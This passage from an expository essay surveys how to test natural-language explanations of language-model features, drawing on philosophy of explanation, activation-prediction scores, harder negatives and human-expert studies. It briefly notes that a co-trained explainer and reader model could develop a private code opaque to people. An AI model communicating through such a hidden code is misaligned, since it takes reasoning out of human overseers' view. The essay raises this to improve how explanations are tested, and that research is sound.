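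The reward models chose the answer with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they showed almost no preference either way, whereas people clearly disliked jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this difference partly to the training data, in which human raters had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. Further training on examples in which the technical answer loses, along with similar examples for length and vagueness, reduced the rate at which the models chose jargon to about 23%.

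The human result fits Cruz and Lombrozo's, because most of these were proper answers in which jargon had replaced plain words, and people like jargon less in such answers. The comparison doesn't test whether jargon makes an explanation with no content seem better, which is the case that matters most for empty descriptions. Reward models also may not behave like the general-purpose models used to judge texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three of those, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old, and found that they differed most from people on length and vagueness, rather than jargon.

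Vagueness may be the more serious weakness for anyone who wants a model to vet descriptions. The reward models chose a vague answer over a specific one about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human verdict on more than half of the pairs. Three of the researchers gave that verdict because the questions needed specialist knowledge. A vague answer makes many broad claims, few of which can be shown to be false, and a model that accepts such answers would probably also accept a description like "fires on important words".

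## What a mechanistic explanation must predict

Testing an explanation with questions, as Cruz and Lombrozo did, works only if the questions are the right ones. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which questions an explanation must answer, and their work leads to a usable definition of an empty explanation.

### Names that stand in for causes

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", and they are delighted. A dormitive virtue is whatever in opium puts people to sleep, so his answer mostly restates the question. But it does place the cause in the opium rather than in the doctor's soothing manner, so it predicts that opium hidden in a cake would still work.

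The physicist Richard Feynman complained about a school science book that asked what makes a wind-up toy move and answered, "Energy makes it go". He objected that the book might as well have said "wakalixes" makes it go, and that one could equally say energy makes the toy stop. He suggested asking pupils to explain what they had learned without using the new word. A child who had taken the toy apart could describe the spring and the gears, but one who had only read the book would have nothing to say. Energy, like flux, is an exact quantity in physics, so the fault lay in how the book used the word.

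In an old story, a physics class feels a metal plate beside a hot radiator and finds that the near side is cool and the far side warm. The teacher asks why, and a student suggests heat conduction. The teacher had turned the plate round just before the class came in. The equations for heat conduction predict that the side near the radiator will be warmer, so a student who applied them would have ruled out conduction as the answer and might then have suspected the teacher. If a student would give the same explanation for a warm near side, that explanation doesn't help predict which side will be warm.

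### Parts, activities and organisation

The wind-up toy's spring and gears form what philosophers now call a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. Organisation includes where the parts are, the order in which they act and how fast they act. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells must be close together for the molecules to get across.

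Machamer and colleagues emphasize the verbs in an explanation. "Cause" and "interact" are too general to explain anything, so an explanation needs more specific verbs such as "push", "burn" or "bind". If a diagram shows a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can supply a verb for an arrow.

They call a description with such gaps a sketch. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. It showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell assembly happens, but had no step that put the amino acids in the right order. A sketch is useful because it shows researchers what is still missing.

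In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses "filler terms" for words that hide gaps in an explanation, such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent". He accepts a filler term if everyone recognises it as a placeholder, or if a scientist can replace it on request with a known activity, as a biologist can with "coding" in DNA. Filler terms become a problem when people forget that "encode", for example, stood for "some-process-we-know-not-what" and feel that they have understood something. Diagrams can mislead in the same way, since a box labelled with a filler term looks just like a box labelled with a real part.

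A filler term can later become the name of a part. Nerve cells fire by letting ions (charged atoms) through their outer membrane, and in the 1960s some researchers began to say that the ions passed through "channels". Craver quotes one of them, Bertil Hille, recalling that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists would stand up at the annual biophysics meeting and ask anyone using the word to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Biologists have since isolated the channels, sequenced their proteins, and learned to alter them. Craver argues that a part belongs in an explanation when several independent methods detect it and people can use it to change other things in the system. By that standard, "channel" was a filler term in 1965 but is not one now.

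Many of Craver's filler terms are everyday words in research on language models. "This neuron encodes sentiment" may be shorthand for a specific claim, such as that the neuron's activation is high on praise and low on complaints, and that later layers use it to choose the next word. It may also mean only that the neuron is somehow related to sentiment. A reader can find out which is meant by asking for the claim to be spelled out.

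The definition of a mechanism does not by itself exclude technobabble, because Quick's marzelvanes, fitted to their shaft to prevent side fumbling, satisfy it in form. A false mechanism can satisfy it too. In 1954, James Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, that each kind of amino acid fits its own kind of hole, and that the order of the holes determines the order of the amino acids. Machamer and colleagues say that this proposal made protein-building intelligible even though it was wrong.

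Biologists could test Watson's holes, whereas no measurement could count against the marzelvanes, because nothing follows from them. If the holes set the order of the amino acids, species with different proteins should have differently shaped RNA. By 1958, biologists knew that the RNA in ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins and contain most of its RNA, hardly varied between species whose DNA varied a great deal. This was strong evidence that the holes did not set the order.

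### What would have happened otherwise

An explanation can have true consequences and still fail to explain, so it matters which consequences it has. On an older view, associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel, explaining an event meant deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances. Woodward's *Explanation* repeats Wesley Salmon's counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is sound, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant.

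Woodward (1997) proposed that an explanation has to show why the actual result was to be expected and also answer "what if things had been different" questions, which ask how the result would have changed under other conditions. If Jones, a man who takes birth control pills, had never taken them, he would still not be pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states the idea more formally. To explain why a quantity E has the value e, one needs

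- a true causal generalisation, E = f(C);
- the actual condition, C = c, from which E = e follows;
- and, from the same f, the values that E would take if C were changed.

The generalisation is causal if some intervention on C would change E. In this account, an intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C. A randomised drug trial is the standard example, because the coin toss that decides who gets the drug can affect patients' health only through the drug.

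For example, the electric field at a distance r from a long, straight, evenly charged wire is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Someone who has this formula can work out that the field will halve at twice the distance and double with twice the charge. They can also see that painting the wire would make no difference, because colour is not in the formula.

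Generalisations also differ in how widely they hold. A spring's pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. Similarly, an explanation of a language model may hold for ordinary English text but fail for computer code.

### A definition of emptiness

What follows from an explanation in principle is one thing, and what a reader can get out of it is another. Testing a written description therefore takes a set of questions with checkable answers, which we can call Q, and a reader, f, who may be a person or a language model. Let S be the reader's score on those questions. The reader answers them in three conditions: with the explanation, with no explanation, and with a shuffled one, which is an explanation of something else. Then

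uplift = S(with the explanation) − max{S(with none), S(with a shuffled one)}.

An explanation is predictively empty for Q and f when its uplift is not above zero.

The formula takes the larger of the two baselines because either one alone can mislead. In an invented example, a feature is active in 50 of 100 passages, and a reader has to say which ones. The reader gets 50 right with no description and 64 with "Fires on important words". But the reader also gets 64 with "Fires on words that carry the meaning", which the explainer wrote for a different feature, so the uplift is zero. A shuffled description can also lower the reader's score. Suppose a wrong description about food makes the reader look for food and get only 42 right. If that were the only baseline, a useless description that leaves the reader at 50 would seem to add eight points.

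The result depends heavily on which shuffled description is used. "Fires on important words" would probably score well above a description of Finnish case endings. It is safer to compare against descriptions from many components, and safer still to add test passages in which other features are active on other important words, because such a broad description cannot distinguish those words from the ones that activate the feature being tested.

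On 100 yes-or-no questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a gain of three or four points may well be luck.

Under this definition, whether a sentence is empty depends on the questions asked. The sentence about the kettle's strip helps a great deal in working out what happens when the strip is missing. Someone who wants to know how much electricity the kettle uses learns nothing from it, though it would be odd to call the sentence empty for that reason.

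Uplift also depends on the reader. A linguist given the description "Sentence-initial second-person possessive determiners" would get a nearly perfect score, while a reader who has never met the word "determiner" might do little better than with no description. A person who repairs kettles gains nothing from reading about the strip, because they could already answer the questions. So when one reader shows no uplift, the text may be empty, or the reader may lack the vocabulary or have known it all already. The way to find out is to test other readers, since technobabble would give none of them any uplift.

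Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that when one model learns to write descriptions and another learns alongside it to read them, the two could develop a private code that looks like gibberish to everyone else. Descriptions in that code would still give a large uplift to the model that had learned to read them. If people are going to use the descriptions, the reader in the test should be a person, or at least a model that has not trained together with the explainer.

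### The barometer

Prediction is not sufficient for explanation. Someone who knows that the local barometer is falling will predict the weather better than someone who has no reading or has one from another town. The uplift is well above zero, but the barometer does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the movement of the needle. Craver gives a similar case in which a model of a rooster's daily rhythms predicts the sunrise.

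More observations of the same kind would not help. Write A for the air pressure, B for the barometer reading and S for the storm. Once a forecaster knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing:

P(S | A, B) = P(S | A).

As Woodward notes, the same equation would hold if the barometer changed the air pressure and the pressure then brought the storm, so the equation doesn't prove that the barometer plays no part in causing the storm. No amount of watching barometers and storms could rule out that possibility from the probabilities alone, but holding the needle still with a finger would quickly settle the question.

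The definition of emptiness can handle this objection if Q includes questions about interventions. A reader who thinks that barometers cause storms will wrongly predict a dry day if asked what will happen when someone holds the needle at "fair". The question has to be about what happens when someone moves the needle, because other "if" statements can be true even though barometers don't cause storms. For example, "If the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way" is true, as Craver observes about a similar sentence.

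Craver finds the same limitation in experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who put a peanut in a clear tube with a trap in its floor and gave chimpanzees a stick to push it out. Three of the seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut, which kept it away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing this. Craver concludes that they had learned a rule without grasping what the trap did. The evidence is a little weaker than he suggests, because the old habit still got them the peanut, so they had no reason to change it.

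A case from the study of nerves is harder to deal with. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current that crosses a nerve cell's membrane when the cell fires:

I = C dV/dt + G₁n⁴(V − V₁) + G₂m³h(V − V₂) + G₃(V − V₃).

V is the voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the flows of potassium, sodium and everything else. n, m and h change with voltage and time, and they control how easily potassium and sodium get through. Hodgkin and Huxley's equation predicts the shape, size and speed of the nerve impulse. It also predicts how the current will change under various experimental interventions, so it passes the test that the barometer fails.

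Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their equation did not explain how the membrane lets ions through. They had chosen n⁴ and m³h because those expressions fitted the measurements, and they wrote that equations "of very different form" could probably have predicted the results equally well. They pictured small particles moving about in the membrane, but said that the equation's success was no evidence for this picture. Craver thinks they were right. The explanation came later, with the discovery that the channels are proteins that change shape. One kind closes when a ball on the end of a protein chain blocks it, so a biologist can predict that cutting the chain will stop the channel from closing in this way. The equation has no term for the ball or the chain, so it can't be used to predict what happens to a nerve without them.

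### Explanations that predict very little

The opposite complaint is that demanding predictions is too strict. Woodward discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which someone's knee hits a desk and an inkwell tips over. The bump explains the spill, although nobody could have predicted the spill that morning or stated a law about knees and inkwells. Historical sciences often explain events this way. Most geologists accept that an asteroid impact played a large part in the dinosaurs' extinction, although no theory of dinosaurs could have predicted the asteroid.

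To pass the test, each explanation only has to correctly answer some question that the reader could not have answered otherwise; it doesn't have to predict the event in advance. *Making Things Happen*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Woodward's 2003 book of that name, describes how his account handles the ink: if someone had stopped the knee, the bottle would have stayed upright. If the asteroid hit, there should be a very large crater of the right age somewhere on Earth, and geologists have since identified one on the coast of Mexico.

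Sketches pass for similar reasons. Zamecnik's diagram implies that a cell without its energy supply will stop making protein, but it doesn't help predict the order of the amino acids. It seems fair to credit a sketch with uplift on the first question and none on the second.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many who write about mechanisms want as much relevant detail as possible, while their critics think that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Craver, who favours detail, admits that a complete description of a mechanism would be too long for any human to use. Uplift measures what a particular reader can do, so extra detail counts in an explanation's favour only if it helps that reader answer more of the questions, and it may lead a reader with limited memory to answer fewer.

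A remaining weakness is that whoever chooses the questions can strongly influence the result. An explainer that does badly on questions about interventions could look excellent on a list without any. Reports of a score therefore need to include the questions, and it would be better still to choose them before anyone has seen the explanation.

### Three grades of explanation

The barometer, the nerve equation and the ion channels suggest three grades of explanation, based on the kind of question each lets us answer.

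| Grade | The explanation predicts | Kettle | Nerve cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: when | when a part is active | The strip is bent whenever the water boils | Sodium channels open early in each impulse |
| 2: what if | what follows if someone changes the part | Without the strip, the kettle goes on boiling | A poison that blocks the sodium channels prevents the impulse |
| 3: how | how the parts together produce the result | Steam bends the strip, which pushes the switch open | The voltage opens the sodium channels, sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, and then the channels close |

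A "how" explanation makes predictions that a "what if" explanation doesn't, because it gives the order in which the parts act. Someone who knows that the strip acts on the switch can predict that if a finger holds the switch closed, the strip will still bend and the kettle will go on boiling. They couldn't predict what the strip would do if they knew only that the kettle doesn't switch off without it, because they wouldn't know that there is a switch between the strip and the current.

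The grades are ordered by how much they reveal about the mechanism, but an explanation can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones. A surgeon may know what happens to patients who lose an organ without knowing what times of day the organ is active. An explanation therefore needs a separate test for each grade it claims.

Most machine-written descriptions of features contain only grade 1 claims. Even when such a description is accurate, the feature could track a behavior without causing it, as a barometer tracks the weather. Some descriptions are worded as causal claims, such as that a feature makes the model more polite. These are grade 2 claims, and testing them requires an experiment that changes the feature.

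### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

One experiment on a language model reached all three grades, at least for a single question. Šekrst and Geld use it as their example of a properly tested explanation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". Either of two methods would produce this answer. The model could have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it could have learned from its training text that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin", without using Texas as a step.

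Lindsey and colleagues first drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how much each contributed to the others. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered. This is grade 1 information, and it doesn't settle whether the Texas feature is a step on the way to "Austin" or becomes active whenever Dallas is mentioned, without affecting the answer.

They then suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, leaving "Dallas" in the question. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If it had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", the change should have made no difference, or might have garbled the answer. The result is what one would expect if the model first finds the state and then uses it to find the capital. This explanation is grade 3 because it lists the steps in order, and it passed a test it could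 have failed.

The swap also helps to settle what the feature stands for. Šekrst and Geld illustrate a general difficulty with labels using an internal state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States, and a list of prompts on which it was active would not show which. An intervention can give better evidence, because someone who thought the feature meant "large southern cities" would have had no particular reason to expect the swap to produce the capital of California.

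To measure this explanation's uplift, the question must not give away the answer. Asked what the model answers when researchers replace the Texas feature with the California feature, many people would guess Sacramento from the names alone, so the explanation would seem to add little. If the question instead calls them feature A and feature B, a reader with no explanation can hardly guess, while one who knows what the features stand for and how the model uses them can work out the answer.

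An important limitation of the experiment is that Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a substitute for Claude Haiku 3.5, a second network that had learned to imitate the model's internal calculations and whose parts are easier to read. Strictly speaking, the attribution graph therefore explains the substitute. It holds for the original only as far as the two work in the same way, and two systems can give the same outputs while working quite differently inside.

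Šekrst and Geld think that this weakens the test without ruining it, because the original model itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented how the original works, changes based on it would tend not to have the predicted effects. That seems right, although one successful swap is a small sample. The swap supports the claim that something in the original model functions as "the state that Dallas is in", but it gives less support to the feature's exact boundaries in the substitute.

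Making the graph also took a great deal of human effort for each prompt, on top of training the substitute. A model has millions of features and answers an enormous number of questions, so nobody could check them all this way. That is probably one reason most tests of machine-written descriptions stay at grade 1 and check only predictions of when a feature is active.

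## Scoring a description by predicting activations

Claims about when a component is active are easy to test, because anyone who can run a model can record its activations on as much text as they like. An explainer first writes a description from passages on which the component is active. A model called the scorer then reads the description along with new passages and predicts where the component is active in them. The tester compares these predictions with the real activations. The passages have to be new because otherwise a description that only listed the words in the old ones would score well.

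### From neurons to features

OpenAI introduced this test in 2023 with its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 wrote each description from the five passages on which the neuron was most active, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 when the two are unrelated. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of what a neuron does on its most active passages. Few descriptions scored that high, and OpenAI found most of the neurons whose descriptions did "not very interesting".

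The typical neuron scored far below 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average score of 0.16 across 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for, so 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.16 to less than 3%.

People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. GPT-4's descriptions improved when it thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's. They also found that descriptions of SAE features score much higher than descriptions of neurons.

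A low score is hard to interpret because the explainer may have missed a pattern, or the component may have no simple pattern to find. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, complain that the usual test makes these two cases hard to tell apart. Even a high score depends a good deal on how the tester calculates it and which passages the scorer sees.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

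OpenAI's method is called simulation. If aₜ is the real activation on token t, âₜ is the predicted one, and ā and m are their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(âₜ − m) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(âₜ − m)²],

where the sums run over every token in every test passage. Here is an invented feature that responds to going back, with the predictions that a scorer might make from two descriptions of it:

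| | We | soon | turned | back | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| "Verbs of going back" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Words about an action" | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

For the specific description, the top of the fraction is 62 and the two sums underneath are 48.8 and 80, so r = 62 / √(48.8 × 80) = 0.99. Predicting 10 instead of 8 barely lowers the score, because a correlation measures only whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Doubling every prediction, for example, would not change the score.

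For the vague description, r = 14.4 / √(48.8 × 19.2) = 0.47. The scorer was wrong about "soon" and did not distinguish "turned" from "back". The vague description still got nearly half the score of the specific one, and about three times the average score for OpenAI's neurons.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues added yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. The earlier description of nouns scored 68% in detection and 56% in fuzzing.

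Both tests can use balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly).

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 50%. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The difference matters in natural text, where a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, and a scorer that always answered "no" would have an ordinary accuracy above 99.99%.

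Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "the" in legal contracts, and the description is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts every marked "the" and rejects other marked words, so the description does well. It does badly in detection because nearly every English passage contains "the", so the scorer answers "yes" almost every time and gets about 50%. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

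They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 passages each, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Simulation would cost $18,700 if the model had to predict one token at a time, which is the only option with some commercial models.

They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, 700 in all, and compared the people's ranking of the descriptions with each test's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The agreement is fair, but a very broad description can fit a passage well, so the ratings are a poor check on whether the tests favour broad descriptions.

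### Broad descriptions and easy negatives

Testing descriptions on active passages and random ones favours descriptions that are too broad. OpenAI credits Leo Gao, a researcher on its neuron project, with first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. Suppose such a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'". The scorer will still predict almost all the activations correctly, because every active passage contains "stop" and few random passages do. The error can only show up in passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the neuron, such as "the bus will stop here".

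The invented feature for going back shows how much the choice of inactive text (the negatives) can change a score. Adding 20 tokens from a price list, on which the feature is inactive and the scorer predicts zero from either description, raises the score of "Words about an action" from 0.47 to 0.60, although the description is no better. Adding the sentence "They then drove off north" instead, with the scorer again predicting 2, 6, 6, 6, 2, lowers the score to 0.31. "Verbs of going back" stays at 0.99 in both cases.

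A description's recall is the share of active passages that it covers, and its precision is the share of covered passages that are active. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline for SAE features, warned that simulation and several similar tests are biased towards recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

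One remedy is to choose harder negatives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, and report that testing on these exposes biases in existing methods. They also blame the format of the descriptions. If a feature responds to both dates and cooking verbs, an explainer that has to write one phrase may describe it too broadly, as something like "everyday information". They found that descriptions improved when they could have several components, which the explainer revised in rounds.

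In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test a harder case, features that supposedly respond to reasoning. Researchers often find these features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. But reasoning tends to come with particular words, perhaps "therefore" or "wait", and a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison. So Ma, Liang and colleagues insert such words into text without reasoning to see whether the feature becomes active. A shopping list with "therefore" added is a better test of a "reasoning" feature than another page of algebra, because it contains the word without the reasoning. They also have a language model search for further counterexamples.

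Broad descriptions also make features hard to tell apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that many distinct features can have the same description. If one feature is active on "stop" in "don't stop" and another on "stop" in "bus stop", "the word 'stop'" could score highly for both. Someone who wanted to switch off one of them would not know which to choose.

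### Fitting only the strongest examples

Descriptions can also be too narrow, particularly when the explainer sees only the passages with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions of more than 500 features. They used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones for each description, with ten of the active passages from each tenth of the range of activation strength. Descriptions based on only the strongest passages were concise and let the scorer reject inactive passages, but the scorer missed many passages on which the feature was weakly active. These descriptions were less accurate on average, in both detection and fuzzing, than descriptions based on a random sample of active passages.

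Sampling from the whole range may instead lead the explainer to write a description that covers every passage but is too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues saw some descriptions that were too narrow and others that were too broad. A tester who scores descriptions only on the strongest passages will notice neither problem, because both kinds of description fit those passages.

The choice of source text also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one of Google's older language models. According to Chen's summary, they found that explanations depend on the data in which researchers look for the top activations. A neuron might seem to be about sport in news stories and about something else in novels. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the source text made little difference to their scores on average. This is somewhat reassuring,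 though an average could hide large changes for individual features. According to Meng and colleagues, summarising the strongest examples was still a prominent method in August 2026.

### Testing the scores

A score is not much use for choosing between descriptions if it cannot distinguish a correct one from one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They illustrate the problem with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the pets, the first three. Their third measure, overlap, is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

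| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" full marks and precision gives them to "cat". Only overlap picks out "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. For the missing-labels test, they take the correct concept and delete half its labels at random, as if the description covered only half of the pets. For the extra-labels test, they add about as many false labels as there are true ones. Either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall. They required a drop of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how many neurons showed it. These are some of the averages over several vision and language models:

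| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of neurons | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and also in versions with simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation on a random sample, overlap, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and precision averaged over different cut-offs. The extra labels were random, whereas a real explainer's mistakes are more like writing "animal" for "dog". However, the results were essentially the same when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories.

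Balanced accuracy fails mainly when a component is rarely active, as SAE features are. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and a broad description covers that passage and one other. The description's precision is 50%, because one of the two passages it covers is inactive. But its balanced accuracy is 99.995%, because it classifies the active passage and 9,998 of the 9,999 inactive ones correctly. A tester who draws 100 inactive passages at random, as Paulo and colleagues did, has about a 1% chance of including the one that the description wrongly covers.

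Detection can still catch descriptions that are far too broad. "Proper nouns and common nouns" covers so much text that testing it on random passages is enough to show the problem. But a description only twice as broad as it should be will usually pass.

OpenAI's correlations have a similar weakness, because many of the test passages were ones that activated the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for descriptions that had very high correlations. In another experiment, they used neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation on a full sample did best, with 0.88 out of 1, but it fell to 0.66 when half the sample came from the top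 activations.

A hundred randomly chosen passages would usually include none that activate a rare feature, and without active passages, no scorer can show that a description works. Some oversampling of strong activations therefore seems unavoidable, and harder negatives are probably the sensible way to compensate.

### Separating the kinds of failure

Even a sound score doesn't show what is wrong with a description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore report several numbers:

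- **Clarity.** A language model writes new passages from the description. Is the feature more active on them than on ordinary text?
- **Responsiveness.** A language model judges which real passages express the described concept. Is the feature more active on those that do?
- **Purity.** Do the passages with the highest activations all express the concept, or do other things activate the feature too?

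A fourth number measures causal effects on the model's output, which none of these can show.

The clarity and responsiveness scores compare every passage that has the concept with every passage that lacks it. If P is the share of these pairs in which the passage with the concept has the higher activation, the score is |2P − 1|, which is 1 when P is 100% and 0 when P is 50%. Purity is the average of the precisions at each passage that has the concept, with all passages ranked by activation. If the first and third passages have the concept and the second does not, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and purity is 0.83.

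One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under her belt", but the explainer described it as "belt". Real passages that activate the feature do contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothes. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. Purity is also low when a description names only the main one of several things that activate a feature, and a description that is too broad lowers both responsiveness and purity.

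Puri and colleagues used these measures to check simulation scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The top 10% of descriptions by simulation score were only marginally better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity, so keeping only those descriptions would have gained very little. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because the explainer had been trained on descriptions with high simulation scores and had learned to write similar ones. The problem may be smaller with an explainer that has not been trained this way.

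They also compared several sets of descriptions for features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. They wrote another with prompts they had improved using FADE, so its good results partly reflect that tuning. The simplest method listed words that were common in a feature's active passages and rare elsewhere, without using a language model.

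| Descriptions | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Word lists | 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The word lists did about as well as Neuronpedia's descriptions, with better responsiveness and worse purity, so a fluent sentence can add little to the list of words it summarises. Better prompts and better explainer models both helped. Purity rose from 0.35 with the small Llama 3.2 1B to 0.73 with GPT-4o.

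Features of the larger SAE scored worse on all three measures, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found that SAEs with more features score higher. The two teams used different models and SAEs, which may fully explain the difference. But a larger SAE also tends to divide concepts more finely, so its features need more precise descriptions. Precision barely improves scores on a test with random negatives, while clarity, the measure that fell most, depends on it heavily.

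### Five doctors

In nearly all these tests, a language model makes the predictions, so they don't show that people can use the descriptions. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, had five medical experts make the predictions instead. Their SAE works on the single list of numbers that a search system produces for each medical text, so its features respond to the subject of a whole passage, such as kidney stones or bone repair. The experts got 30 passages, each paired with the description of one feature, and rated how likely that feature was to be active on a scale from 1 to 4. The paired feature was active in 15 of the passages.

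The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, and guessing gives 0.5. Taken together, the experts were right on 27 of the 30 passages, and all three mistakes were active passages they judged inactive.

This is good evidence that some machine-written descriptions let people predict what a feature will do. With only 30 passages, though, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. More importantly, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, whereas the SAE in their main tests has 3,072 features. The result therefore measures their best descriptions, and the average one is probably a good deal worse. When a small language model did the predicting for a wider range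 of features, the correlation was only 0.44 on the kind of text the SAE had learned from, the same as for word lists, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections.

The experts also never tried the task without a description or with one for a different feature, so the study doesn't measure uplift directly. They saw equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so their baseline was presumably close to guessing. That assumption is much less safe for automatic scores, because Chen found that simple rules that don't use the description can score well on some of the standard test sets. Chen also cites work in which SAEs trained on random models scored almost as high as those trained on real ones.

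## Whether a high score depends on the description and on the trained model

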